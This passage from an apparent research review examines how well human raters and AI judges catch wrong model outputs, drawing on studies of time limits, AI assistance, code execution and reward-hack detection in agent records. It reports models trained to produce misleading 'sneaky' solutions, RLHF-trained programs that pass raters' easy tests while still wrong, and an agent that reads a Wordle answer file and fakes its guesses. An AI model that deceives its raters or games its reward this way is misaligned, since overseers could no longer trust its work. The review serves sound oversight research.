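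In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) later raised the time limit to five minutes. They used 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group of 32 freelancers, and let them abstain. With the passage and snippets but no arguments, these judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1% and abstained on the rest. If they had guessed instead of abstaining, they would have been right about 79% of the time, 5 to 7 percentage points more than the crowdworkers who had 90 seconds and similar help. The gain is modest for the extra time, and the choice of better judges might explain all of it.

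Few of these judges seem to have wanted the full five minutes. In the pilot, they first read the arguments or snippets without a time limit and could then look at the passage for up to five minutes. The median judge in the better half spent 117 seconds on the passage, and three-quarters of the responses took 195 seconds or less.

In the main task, the judges gave a second verdict after seeing further material, with up to five more minutes. Accuracy stayed at 74.8% for judges without arguments. When the researchers changed the incentives so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, correct answers rose from 63.3% on the first verdict to 66.7% on the second, while wrong ones stayed at 13.7%. The second look may have helped a little here, but the extra material could explain the rise as well as the extra time, and the rates of correct and incorrect answers did not differ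 significantly between first and second verdicts.

The reading experiments suggest that the large gain comes from reading the whole passage, and that people rarely do this just because the time limit allows it. QuALITY's unhurried readers were instructed to read everything carefully, and they had a good reason to do so because they had to answer 20 questions about the same text.

### When the output takes longer to check

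The time a rater needs also depends on the output, and training can make a model's outputs easier or harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school maths problems and models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

In each round, they first trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. It earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. The next round's verifier learned from a mixture of the solutions produced so far, which made it harder to fool.

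Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge the solutions under a time limit. As the prover trained, people became more accurate on the helpful solutions and less accurate on the sneaky ones. When GPT-4 graded the sneaky solutions step by step, it rated more of the reasoning as correct in later rounds, which suggests that the flaws were becoming subtler. The prover had trained only against small models, but its ability to mislead them carried over to people working under a time limit.

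The same time cap can therefore allow closer checking of one model's outputs than another's. Three minutes might be enough for one model's outputs but too short for its successor's, even if the raters and problems stay the same. More time would probably have recovered much of the lost accuracy here, since most adults can redo a grade-school calculation if they are patient enough.

Sneaky training is more extreme than ordinary RLHF because it uses the true answers to deliberately reward wrong ones. But outputs can become hard to check even when training doesn't reward misleading people. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer, it solved more problems but wrote solutions that people found difficult to evaluate in limited time. Training for checkability as well kept the solutions easier to judge but made the prover somewhat less accurate. A developer can therefore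 reduce the time raters need instead of paying for more.

### Errors that more time won't expose

Raters miss some errors however long they look. GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry by Rein and colleagues, is an extreme case, because its writers designed the questions to resist web searches. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field were right 34% of the time, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted access to the web. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field were right 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting problems they identified in retrospect.

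If people who don't know an answer guess at random among four options, the share they really know is

share known = (accuracy − 25%) / 75%

This gives 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts. The half-hour is how long the non-experts took rather than a time they were assigned, so we can't tell from their results whether accuracy levelled off early or rose slowly throughout. But 30 minutes is far longer than the time limits in the reading experiments, and knowledge of the field clearly helped more than anything the non-experts found in that time.

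The difference between errors that need more reading and errors that need more knowledge can be put in a simple formula:

miss rate after t minutes = starting miss rate × (1 − k × F(t))

Here k is the share of errors that the rater could recognise on reaching the relevant evidence, and F(t) is the share of the evidence that the rater can read in t minutes. Suppose raters accept 60% of wrong outputs before checking anything, reject every output in which they find an error, and need 16 minutes to read the whole source. If the evidence is equally likely to be anywhere in the source, the miss rates are as follows.

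| Errors the rater could recognise | 0 minutes | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 minutes | 32 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 60% | 45% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| One in five | 60% | 57% | 54% | 48% | 48% |

Both curves go flat after 16 minutes. By then, a rater who only needed time to read has found all the errors, while a rater who lacks the necessary knowledge has read most of them without recognizing them.

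Real curves won't be this straight. Raters who search for promising lines first will make most of their gains early. If raters can see an error only by connecting several distant parts of a text, the miss rate may hardly move until they have read most of it and then fall quickly. The flat result between 60 and 120 seconds in Parrish and colleagues' pilot could therefore mean that judges hadn't yet read enough to benefit from extra time. QuALITY's unhurried readers suggest that a longer limit would have helped.

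Reading is the main obstacle in Wen and colleagues' reading task, so a time limit well above three minutes should lower the miss rate if raters spend the extra time reading. It is less clear whether more time would help with their programming task. Some bugs become obvious once a student has traced the code carefully, but a student who doesn't understand the algorithm may study a wrong program for an hour and still accept it.

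## Do search results, source documents and AI assistants make raters more accurate?

Search results, source passages and AI assistants usually make people more accurate on average, but they can make people less accurate on the cases that matter most for reward hacking. People who see an AI's verdict agree with it more often, whether it is right or wrong. People who see only the evidence behind the verdict gain somewhat less accuracy when the AI is right, but lose little or no accuracy when it is wrong.

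Most of this research is about people who check facts with an AI's help. The AI's answer is both their tool and an output they may wrongly accept, so these experiments measure something close to a false positive rate. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept an AI's answer but would have judged better alone.

### Wikipedia passages or a ChatGPT explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, recruited 80 people online and split them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset whose writers used Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool other people. One group saw only the claim. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, the third an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict, the fourth ChatGPT's arguments for both sides,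 and the fifth both the paragraphs and the explanation.

People who saw only the claim judged it correctly 59% of the time. Accuracy was 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. People took 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.01 minutes with the explanation. On these figures, the explanation looks like the better tool because it gave about the same accuracy in 40% of the time.

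It looks much worse on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. People who read a wrong explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had the paragraphs and 49% for those who had only the claim. When ChatGPT was right, the figures were 87%, 79% and 61%. The averages hide the damage because ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims:

average accuracy = (share AI gets right × accuracy on those) + (share AI gets wrong × accuracy on those)

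If accuracy on each kind of claim stayed the same, people would be more accurate with explanations than with paragraphs only if the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. If it was right half the time, they would average 61% with explanations and 66.5% with paragraphs. Whether an AI assistant helps therefore depends on how often it is right about the outputs raters have to check, which its accuracy on ordinary claims may not predict well.

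Si and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind current models. A newer model would be right more often, so people who read its explanations would be more accurate on average, but they might not be any better at rejecting its remaining errors.

Two of the groups read the same ChatGPT explanations, but only one also had the source paragraphs, so comparing them shows what source documents add when the output is fixed. Both groups agreed with 87% of ChatGPT's right verdicts. The group without the paragraphs agreed with 65% of its wrong verdicts, and the group with them agreed with 57%. That 8-point difference was not statistically significant, but each person saw only about four wrong explanations. Given how much participants varied, the true effect could be anything from no benefit to a drop of about 20 points.

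People who had both the paragraphs and an explanation did look at the paragraphs. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, and most of those who rejected a wrong explanation cited the paragraphs as their reason. But they were right about only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for people who had the paragraphs alone. The ten paragraphs totaled about 1,880 words, which would take almost eight minutes to read at a typical speed, so people must have skimmed. A confident explanation may have influenced what they took from the text. Wen and colleagues' readers similarly had a long passage and an argument for one answer.

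*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) found the same trade-off in randomized experiments where people researched products to buy. They worked faster with a search tool built on a language model than with an ordinary search engine. Their decisions were about as accurate when the model's information was reliable, but they relied too much on the model when its information was wrong. Highlighting information according to the model's confidence helped them spot more of the errors.

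### Taking an AI assistant apart

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind that came closer to the work of RLHF raters. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The gold label was the majority verdict of three people specially trained in fact-checking.

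The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues had trained to check facts in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. A program rejected any quotation that did not match the search results word for word. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority as the assistant's confidence.

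The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual raters without it averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. A developer would want to send these sentences to human raters, so the researchers asked which parts of the assistant's output would help people judge them.

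Separate groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, worked under ten conditions. One group had no assistance, and the other nine saw different combinations of an AI assistant's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, or a debate between two opposing analyses. All the raters, including the unassisted group, could search the web, so the experiment measured how much the assistant helped people who could already look things up themselves. A comparison with raters who had no tools might have shown larger gains.

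On the 280 sentences, raters without assistance were right 67.3% of the time. (A chart caption gives 69.3%, but the appendix and the more detailed results support the lower figure.) Accuracy was barely higher, at 68.7%, when raters saw only the assistant's search results. Search results with selected quotations raised it to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement (p = 0.023). This is not very strong evidence, because nine forms of help were tested. If none of them worked, chance would still produce at least one result that good roughly a fifth of the time.

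When the assistant's verdict was right, raters with search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% unaided. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% unaided, so the evidence did not measurably reduce their accuracy.

Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts did better still when the assistant was right, with 86% accuracy. On sentences the assistant got wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they got only about 45% of these sentences right. They relied too much on the assistant even though the interface had warned them in several places that it could be misleading.

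Showing a confidence score did not prevent overreliance either. Raters overrelied on the assistant when they saw its verdict and confidence without the reasoning, and also when they saw everything. The verdict alone caused a smaller fall that was not quite significant. The highlighting in the shopping experiments may have worked better because it pointed to specific information, whereas a single score for a whole sentence does not show raters where to look.

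Every form of assistance made raters slower, so extra time might explain some of the benefit from quotations. Time can't easily explain all of the benefit, because raters with search results alone took longest and gained almost nothing. Selecting the relevant lines for raters seems to have helped, as it did for Parrish and colleagues' judges, who did better with snippets from a passage than with the passage alone.

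Jain and colleagues acknowledge that, in dividing the results, they counted the assistant as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if its quotations were accurate and relevant. Raters who didn't see the verdict may sometimes have drawn the right conclusion from good evidence that the assistant had misread. The result therefore doesn't show that these raters could cope with bad evidence.

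### When raters had more practice

The benefit from quotations disappeared in a later wave of the experiment, which drew on the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience with this and similar tasks. Unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided accuracy was 74.1%, slightly higher than raters with quotations had achieved in the earlier wave.

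Search results and quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy. The fullest assistance, with reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score, reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The assistant had not changed, but raters could now lose more accuracy by following it.

The unaided raters may have improved because they had learned the task, because they were taking longer, or because the better raters were more likely to come back. Raters completed 25.2 ratings per hour in the first wave (2.4 minutes each) and 13.0 in the last (4.6 minutes each). But the second figure is an average over four groups, three of which had assistance, and assistance slows raters down. The unaided raters probably spent less than 4.6 minutes per sentence, but the paper doesn't give a separate rate for them.

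The same uncertainty affects the study's most practical result. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used the majority vote of several human raters. This combination judged 89.3% of all sentences correctly with unaided raters from the first wave, and 91.3% with raters who later had the quotations. But it also reached 90.3% with unaided raters from the last wave, so about half of the two-point gain may have come from more experienced or slower raters rather than from the quotations.

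### Evidence to interpret and verdicts to adopt

Both studies suggest that evidence and verdicts affect people differently, and so does an experiment with clickable links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults right and wrong answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of an earlier group had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers tended to look more plausible than its right ones.

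In the table, each AI answer counts as an output that people accept or reject. Where people did not see the AI's verdict, "accepted" means they reached the same verdict independently. The d-prime values, which measure discrimination, are rough because they come from group averages.

| Study | What people saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
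| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 |
| | Passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 |
| | Explanation with verdict | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |
| | Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 |
| Jain and colleagues, second wave | No assistance | 71% | 39% | 0.85 |
| | Search results and quotations | 79% | 36% | 1.18 |
| | The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 55% | about 0.95 |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
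| | Answer and links | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| | Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| | Answer, links and explanation | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

In all three studies, people who saw evidence without an explanation accepted right answers more often and wrong answers less often, though the drop for wrong answers was tiny in the DeepMind experiment. People who saw an explanation with a verdict accepted both right and wrong answers more often. In signal detection theory terms, these explanations gave people some information but also made them more willing to agree with the AI.

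ChatGPT's explanations improved discrimination a great deal compared with showing raters the claim alone, because ChatGPT had read the ten paragraphs and passed on some of their content. But showing raters the paragraphs themselves improved discrimination at least as much, without pulling raters towards ChatGPT's verdict. In the DeepMind experiment, adding reasoning and verdicts to the quotations appears to have lowered discrimination.

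A likely reason is that raters can adopt a verdict without checking it. Quotations and passages require raters to work out what the text implies, and they may notice that it doesn't support the output. An explanation does much of this reasoning for them, and raters who read only the explanation can do little to test it beyond checking that it is consistent with itself.

People do notice when an explanation contradicts itself. When people correctly overruled a wrong ChatGPT explanation, this was the reason about 41% of the time. Three of Theta's wrong answers also had contradictory explanations. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. If newer models contradict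 themselves less often, raters who see only explanations will have fewer clues that an answer is wrong.

Experts have this problem too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They flagged only 44% of the errors, along with 10% of the correct ratings. They revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21% of the time) than after seeing a correct rating (17%), so they didn't always revise when they noticed a mistake.

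### Hearing both sides

Developers could ask an AI to explain both sides of a claim instead of giving a single verdict. This reduces overreliance, but it often removes most of the benefit of the AI's help too. When Si and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim, their accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims that ChatGPT's ordinary explanation got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims it got right. ChatGPT could argue persuasively for the wrong side, sometimes by inventing a fact. In one example, it supported a false claim by saying that a baseball manager ranked third in all-time wins, when he ranked fifth.

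Debate did no better in the DeepMind experiment. Raters who saw two opposing analyses were right 64.9% of the time on the difficult sentences, the lowest accuracy of the ten groups, though not significantly below that of unaided raters. They did not overrely on the assistant, but they learned little from it. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue for both sides, so a better debate might have helped more.

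In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal posts on a mock social media site and choose the German legal provision each post violated. One group saw a suggested provision with a short rationale, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the competing arguments chose the right provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. The single suggestion let people decide faster when it was correct, but it did not improve the reasons people gave for their reports and sometimes made them worse.

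Competing arguments may have been more useful here because most people know little about German criminal law. The arguments could teach them what each provision covers, which they could then compare with the post in front of them. Someone judging a baseball statistic can't tell from the claim alone which argument is true, and needs an outside source.

### Getting raters to open the evidence

In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, so the sources couldn't have made them more accurate. Only 45 clicked at least one link every time they had the chance. Participants were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked and 49.2% when they didn't, but they took about twice as long when they clicked (2.11 minutes instead of 1.08). More careful people may click more, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show how much the sources helped.

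People open evidence much more often when it is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims. For each claim, people had five minutes and two documents they could open in the same window. Sixty-four per cent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Explanations reduced this checking. Between 55 and 57% of people given explanations opened every document, compared with 83% of those without.

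Yet the explanations did not cause overreliance in this experiment. People used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and explanations made no significant difference to either rate. Warren and colleagues suggest that easy access to the evidence made people more critical. But their participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so they could turn down a wrong verdict without deciding what was true. That is easier than the task in the other studies, which may partly explain why people accepted fewer wrong answers here. Everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

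*Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) asked crowd workers to rate the truthfulness of statements and required them to justify each rating with a web address from a search engine. The researchers removed the fact-checking websites PolitiFact and ABC from the results so workers couldn't copy their verdicts. Most chose one of the first few results, often from Wikipedia, YouTube or a major newspaper, and nobody looked beyond the first page.

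*The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020) used the same approach for claims about the pandemic, and about 40% of workers chose the top result. In a later batch of workers, described in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), fewer than 20% did. About 12% of the web addresses in the first study came from the fact-checking site Snopes. A worker who finds a claim on Snopes can adopt the site's verdict, which is usually good, but no such page will exist for most of what a language model writes.

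Soprano's *In Crowd Veritas* (2023) reviews this line of work and concludes that crowd workers' judgments often agree with those of experts and improve with experience. Because workers had to give a source in all of these experiments, we can't tell how much that requirement contributed. A developer could use the sources to see where each rater looked and find raters who aren't checking, but this record is easy to fake because a rater can paste in the top result without reading it.

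### When searching leads raters astray

Search can also make people more likely to believe something false. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which people judged popular news articles. Professional fact-checkers provided the gold labels. In the first experiment, people rated about 36% of false or misleading articles as true when encouraged to search online first, compared with about 30% when not encouraged.

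The effect was similar when the same people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called an article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. The effect remained after a wait of three to six months, when more fact-checks might have appeared.

Aslett and colleagues attribute much of this to data voids, topics on which a search returns little reliable information. Low-quality sites often copy each other's stories and use distinctive phrases, so someone who searches for a phrase from a false article may find several pages that repeat it. In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded people's Google results and found that those who saw lower-quality results were more likely to believe false articles. Searching also increased belief in true articles,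 at least those from low-quality sources, so in those cases it seems to have made people more willing to believe a story whether or not it was true.

These articles had been chosen for their popularity, and websites repeated the claims in many of them. Websites usually don't repeat a language model's ordinary factual errors, so a search is more likely to expose them. A search is more likely to mislead raters when a model repeats a falsehood that is already common online, or when the subject is so recent or obscure that reliable pages are scarce. The assistant in the DeepMind experiment could mislead raters in the same way, because its check on quotations confirmed only that the words appeared in the search results, not that they were true.

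## Does running code, or seeing an agent's full record, expose more hacks?

Running a program exposes a bug only if the rater tries an input that triggers it, and raters tend to try easy inputs. AI judges choose correct programs over wrong ones much more often when they can run the code, but they still make many mistakes. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, and some of their hacks are visible only in the record of those actions. AI judges can detect many hacks from these records, but they have done worse on datasets of long records.

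### Programs that pass the rater's tests

The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run each program on inputs they chose. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, even though the model never saw those tests in training. Training had rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest benchmark tests, the ones the original model's programs passed most often. Raters in the pilot had also avoided complicated inputs, such as large numbers.

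In the paper's main example, the program the model wrote after RLHF passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The program it wrote before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but raters could easily find its mistake.

This result would be very unlikely if the rater's tests had been as hard as the benchmark's. A program that passes 26.8% of tests has about a 2% chance of passing three picked at random (0.268³), while one that passes 58.3% has about a 20% chance. Harder tests would probably have exposed the worse program first, but easy tests gave the rater seemingly good evidence for accepting it.

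The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more branching paths and fewer helper functions, which are small named parts that a reader can check one at a time. In the example, the earlier program's mistake was in a short function called "check", while the later program had no helper functions and used nested loops and conditions. Raters who can't follow a program have to rely more on their tests.

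Raters often began by looking for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these, which was an improvement but also left raters with fewer clues that a program was wrong.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that the reward favoured programs that handle easy inputs, which are the ones people tend to test. Either way, raters who could run code still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

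### How many tests a rater needs

Suppose a bug shows up on a share p of possible inputs, and a rater tries n inputs picked independently at random. Then

chance of missing the bug = (1 − p)^n

If a bug shows up on 5% of inputs, a rater who runs three tests will miss it 86% of the time. A rater who runs 30 will miss it 21% of the time, and it takes 59 tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

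Three passed tests should therefore hardly change a rater's mind. If half of all programs are correct and every wrong one has a bug like this, passing three tests raises the chance that a program is correct from 50% to 54%. Passing 30 tests raises it to 82%. A rater who accepts every program that passes three tests will accept 86% of the wrong ones.

Real raters don't pick inputs at random. An experienced programmer might try an empty list or the largest permitted number and find the bug at once. A rater who sticks to easy inputs can do much worse than the formula suggests, especially if training has removed the bugs that easy inputs reveal. If only 0.5% of easy inputs trigger the bug, 30 easy tests will miss it 86% of the time, which is no better than three random tests in the first example. More time would help this rater little unless they used it to write different kinds of tests.

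### Votes cast after running the code

Outside programming contests, people often want a web page or a game, and running the code lets them see whether it looks and works as they hoped. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where users ask for a program, see two anonymous models' code and what it produces when run, and vote for the better attempt. Before voting, they can click through the running program and edit its code.

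Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to see code run to judge it reliably. But they didn't ask anyone to vote both before and after seeing the results, so their data can't show how often execution changes people's preferences. A rough substitute is to compare the model ranking from their site, BigCodeArena, with the ranking from coding questions on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. The rank correlation is 0.68, where 1 would mean an identical order. The rankings differ somewhat, but the two sites also have different voters and requests, and BigCodeArena ranked only ten models.

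Zhuo and colleagues tested 15 language models as judges, asking them to predict about 4,700 of the human votes, first from the code alone and then with its output, which could include error messages and screenshots. Seeing the output raised agreement with the votes for 13 of the models, by about 2 to 9 percentage points. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%.

The exceptions were two versions of InternVL3, the larger of which fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Both got worse on every kind of task except problem solving, where the output is probably mostly text. They may therefore have had trouble interpreting screenshots. Across the four topics of diagrams, games, problem solving and web pages, execution helped the other 13 models most with diagrams (an average gain of 13.7 points) and least with web pages (3.4 points). A diagram is hard to picture from its code, while the screenshots showed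 only how a web page looked at the start, which may not reveal whether its buttons work.

These gains don't show that the judges got better at finding errors, because the gold labels were the votes of people who had seen the code run. A judge given the same evidence should agree with those people more often, whether or not they were right. People also voted for the program they preferred, which could still contain a bug.

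Users usually looked at the running programs only briefly. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which they clicked, typed or scrolled, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. To check the quality of the votes, Zhuo and colleagues had two experienced programmers judge 470 of the comparisons again, with instructions to run all the code and a limit of ten minutes per comparison. The programmers agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time.

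The original votes therefore matched the experts' about as well as the experts matched each other. This agreement supports using the votes to learn which program people prefer. It is weaker evidence that the votes catch hidden bugs, because the original voter and both experts could all miss an error that appears only on unusual inputs.

### AI reviewers and invented bugs

An AI can also read the program and point out possible errors to the rater. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-4 family, which are now far behind the best available. The researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code and compared it with contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training.

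The contractors had good conditions for finding the bugs that other contractors had deliberately inserted. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and consult reference manuals. They took a median of about 50 minutes per example, compared with the ten-minute cap in Wen and colleagues' study. Yet CriticGPT, and even ordinary ChatGPT, caught substantially more of the bugs than they did.

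The choice of bugs probably didn't favour the AI. The contractors who inserted them were told to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. McAleese and colleagues attribute the human reviewers' poor results mainly to their reviews being short. They also mention reviewers not knowing particular Python libraries, among other gaps in knowledge, and the difficulty of some bugs. The reviewers had 50 minutes and could run the code, but this evidently didn't ensure a thorough review.

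Contractors wrote more comprehensive reviews when they started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. But CriticGPT alone reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than contractors alone, and contractors using it did so at a rate in between. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

A critic that lists more problems will find more real bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by changing the length of CriticGPT's critiques, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training a model. In RLHF, an invented bug can lead a rater to reject good work, and training would then discourage that work.

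The experiment couldn't measure this harm, or show whether critics help raters tell buggy programs from correct ones, because both of its main test sets consisted of programs with known bugs.

A further test used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem with one of these answers, a person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that a first rater had called flawless. This comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had singled out. Some people may also have accepted problems that CriticGPT had invented, and there were no gold labels to check their judgments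 against.

### AI judges that choose their own tools

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI judge that can use web search, code execution and a mathematics checker to pick the better of two answers.

The system first asks a language model a few questions about each answer, such as whether it would help to run code. Depending on the replies, it then uses one or more tools:

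- The fact-checker splits an answer into separate claims and searches the web for each one.
- The code tool runs the program and can write extra tests for it.
- The mathematics checker uses code to verify calculations.

A language model then reads the results alongside the two answers and makes the final choice. If no tool seems useful for either answer, the system uses an ordinary AI judge without tools. If a tool seems useful for only one of the two answers, the system picks between the two methods at random.

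Findeis and colleagues added these tools to several existing judges. The table gives results for two kinds of answer. ArenaHard is a judge based on GPT-4o with a long prompt that tells it to write its own answer before comparing the others.

| Answers to compare | Judge | Agreement with gold labels without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o with a short prompt | 63% | 81% |
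| | ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short prompt | 31% | 71% |
| | ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |

The programming problems came from the hardest part of APPS, the benchmark that Wen and colleagues used. Each pair contained a correct reference solution and a wrong one by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges picked the correct program only 26 to 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may have favoured GPT-4's style because it resembled their own. When the code was run, the judges picked the correct program in most cases, but they still chose the wrong one more than a quarter of the time.

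For long factual answers, a better prompt improved agreement with the gold label almost as much as the tools did. GPT-4o reached 78% agreement with the ArenaHard prompt alone, and web search added only two points. People who judged the same pairs agreed with the gold label about 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie. The researchers had inserted the factual errors themselves, so these results may not hold for errors that models make naturally.

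Tools were less useful for mathematics. On 116 problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools agreed with the gold label only about 56% of the time, and ArenaHard, which had no tools, did better. On another set of mathematics problems, judges with tools beat ArenaHard. One possible reason for the weak result is that code can confirm a calculation without showing whether it is the right calculation for the problem.

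On simple programming tasks, the tools made judges up to 9 points less accurate. The GPT-4-style judges were already right more than 97% of the time, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that running the code introduced new mistakes. The same tool can help a weak judge and harm a strong one. If a judge always follows a tool that is right 90% of the time, its accuracy will rise to 90% if it started at 60%, but fall to 90% if it started at 97%.

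The system also sometimes used tools on answers they weren't meant for, or picked the wrong tool. It almost always used a tool for the three kinds of answer it was designed for. For other kinds, it used the ordinary judge 73.9% of the time and tools the rest of the time, and accuracy fell by at most about 2 points. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of the system's mistakes and found the wrong tool in nine. In some cases, it checked facts when it should have preferred an answer that refused an unsafe request. In 18 of the 30, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

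### The record of an agent's work

Anyone who wants to test a program can usually see all of it, but an agent's final result may reveal little about how the agent reached it. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent playing Wordle, a word-guessing game, that reads the answer from a file and then makes up plausible guesses. Someone who saw only the guesses would have little reason to suspect anything, but the record of the agent's actions shows it opening the file.

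RH-Detect combines eleven public datasets of reward hacks and honest work. Quan and colleagues tested AI judges on 5,021 records from six of these datasets. Each record contained the task and the model's response, including any tool calls, and the judge estimated the probability that the response was a hack. They scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen hack a higher probability than a randomly chosen honest record. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

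They also compared several levels of evidence by showing the same judges different parts of the records. Some versions left out the reasoning the model wrote while working on the task.

| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen 3.5 Flash | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 0.779 | 0.977 | 0.816 |
| Record without the model's reasoning | 0.849 | 0.950 | 0.816 |
| The model's reasoning only | 0.655 | 0.645 | 0.588 |
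| Excerpts that the judge selected | not tested | 0.958 | 0.788 |
| Excerpts that GPT-5 Nano selected | not tested | 0.879 | not tested |

The first judge rated 4,988 records and the other two rated 800, so the figures are best compared within a column. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the strongest of the three, did best with the whole record. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, did better without the reasoning. It may have failed to follow the longer text or accepted the justifications in it. Judging from the reasoning alone worked poorly, perhaps partly because some records contained little or none.

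Showing raters only the suspicious parts of a record could save them time, but a judge can't recognise a hack if the excerpts omit the relevant action. Qwen 3.5 Flash lost little accuracy when it selected the excerpts itself, but much more when the weaker GPT-5 Nano selected them.

Quan and colleagues tested judges on six datasets, two of which, MALT and TRACE, consist of agents' long records of tool use. Of the judges tested on all six, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four, mostly because they missed more hacks. The share of hacks they caught fell by 24.7 to 28.4 points. GPT-5 Nano, which flagged 35.3% of records with no hack across all the datasets, was 9.4 points more accurate on the long records than on the rest.

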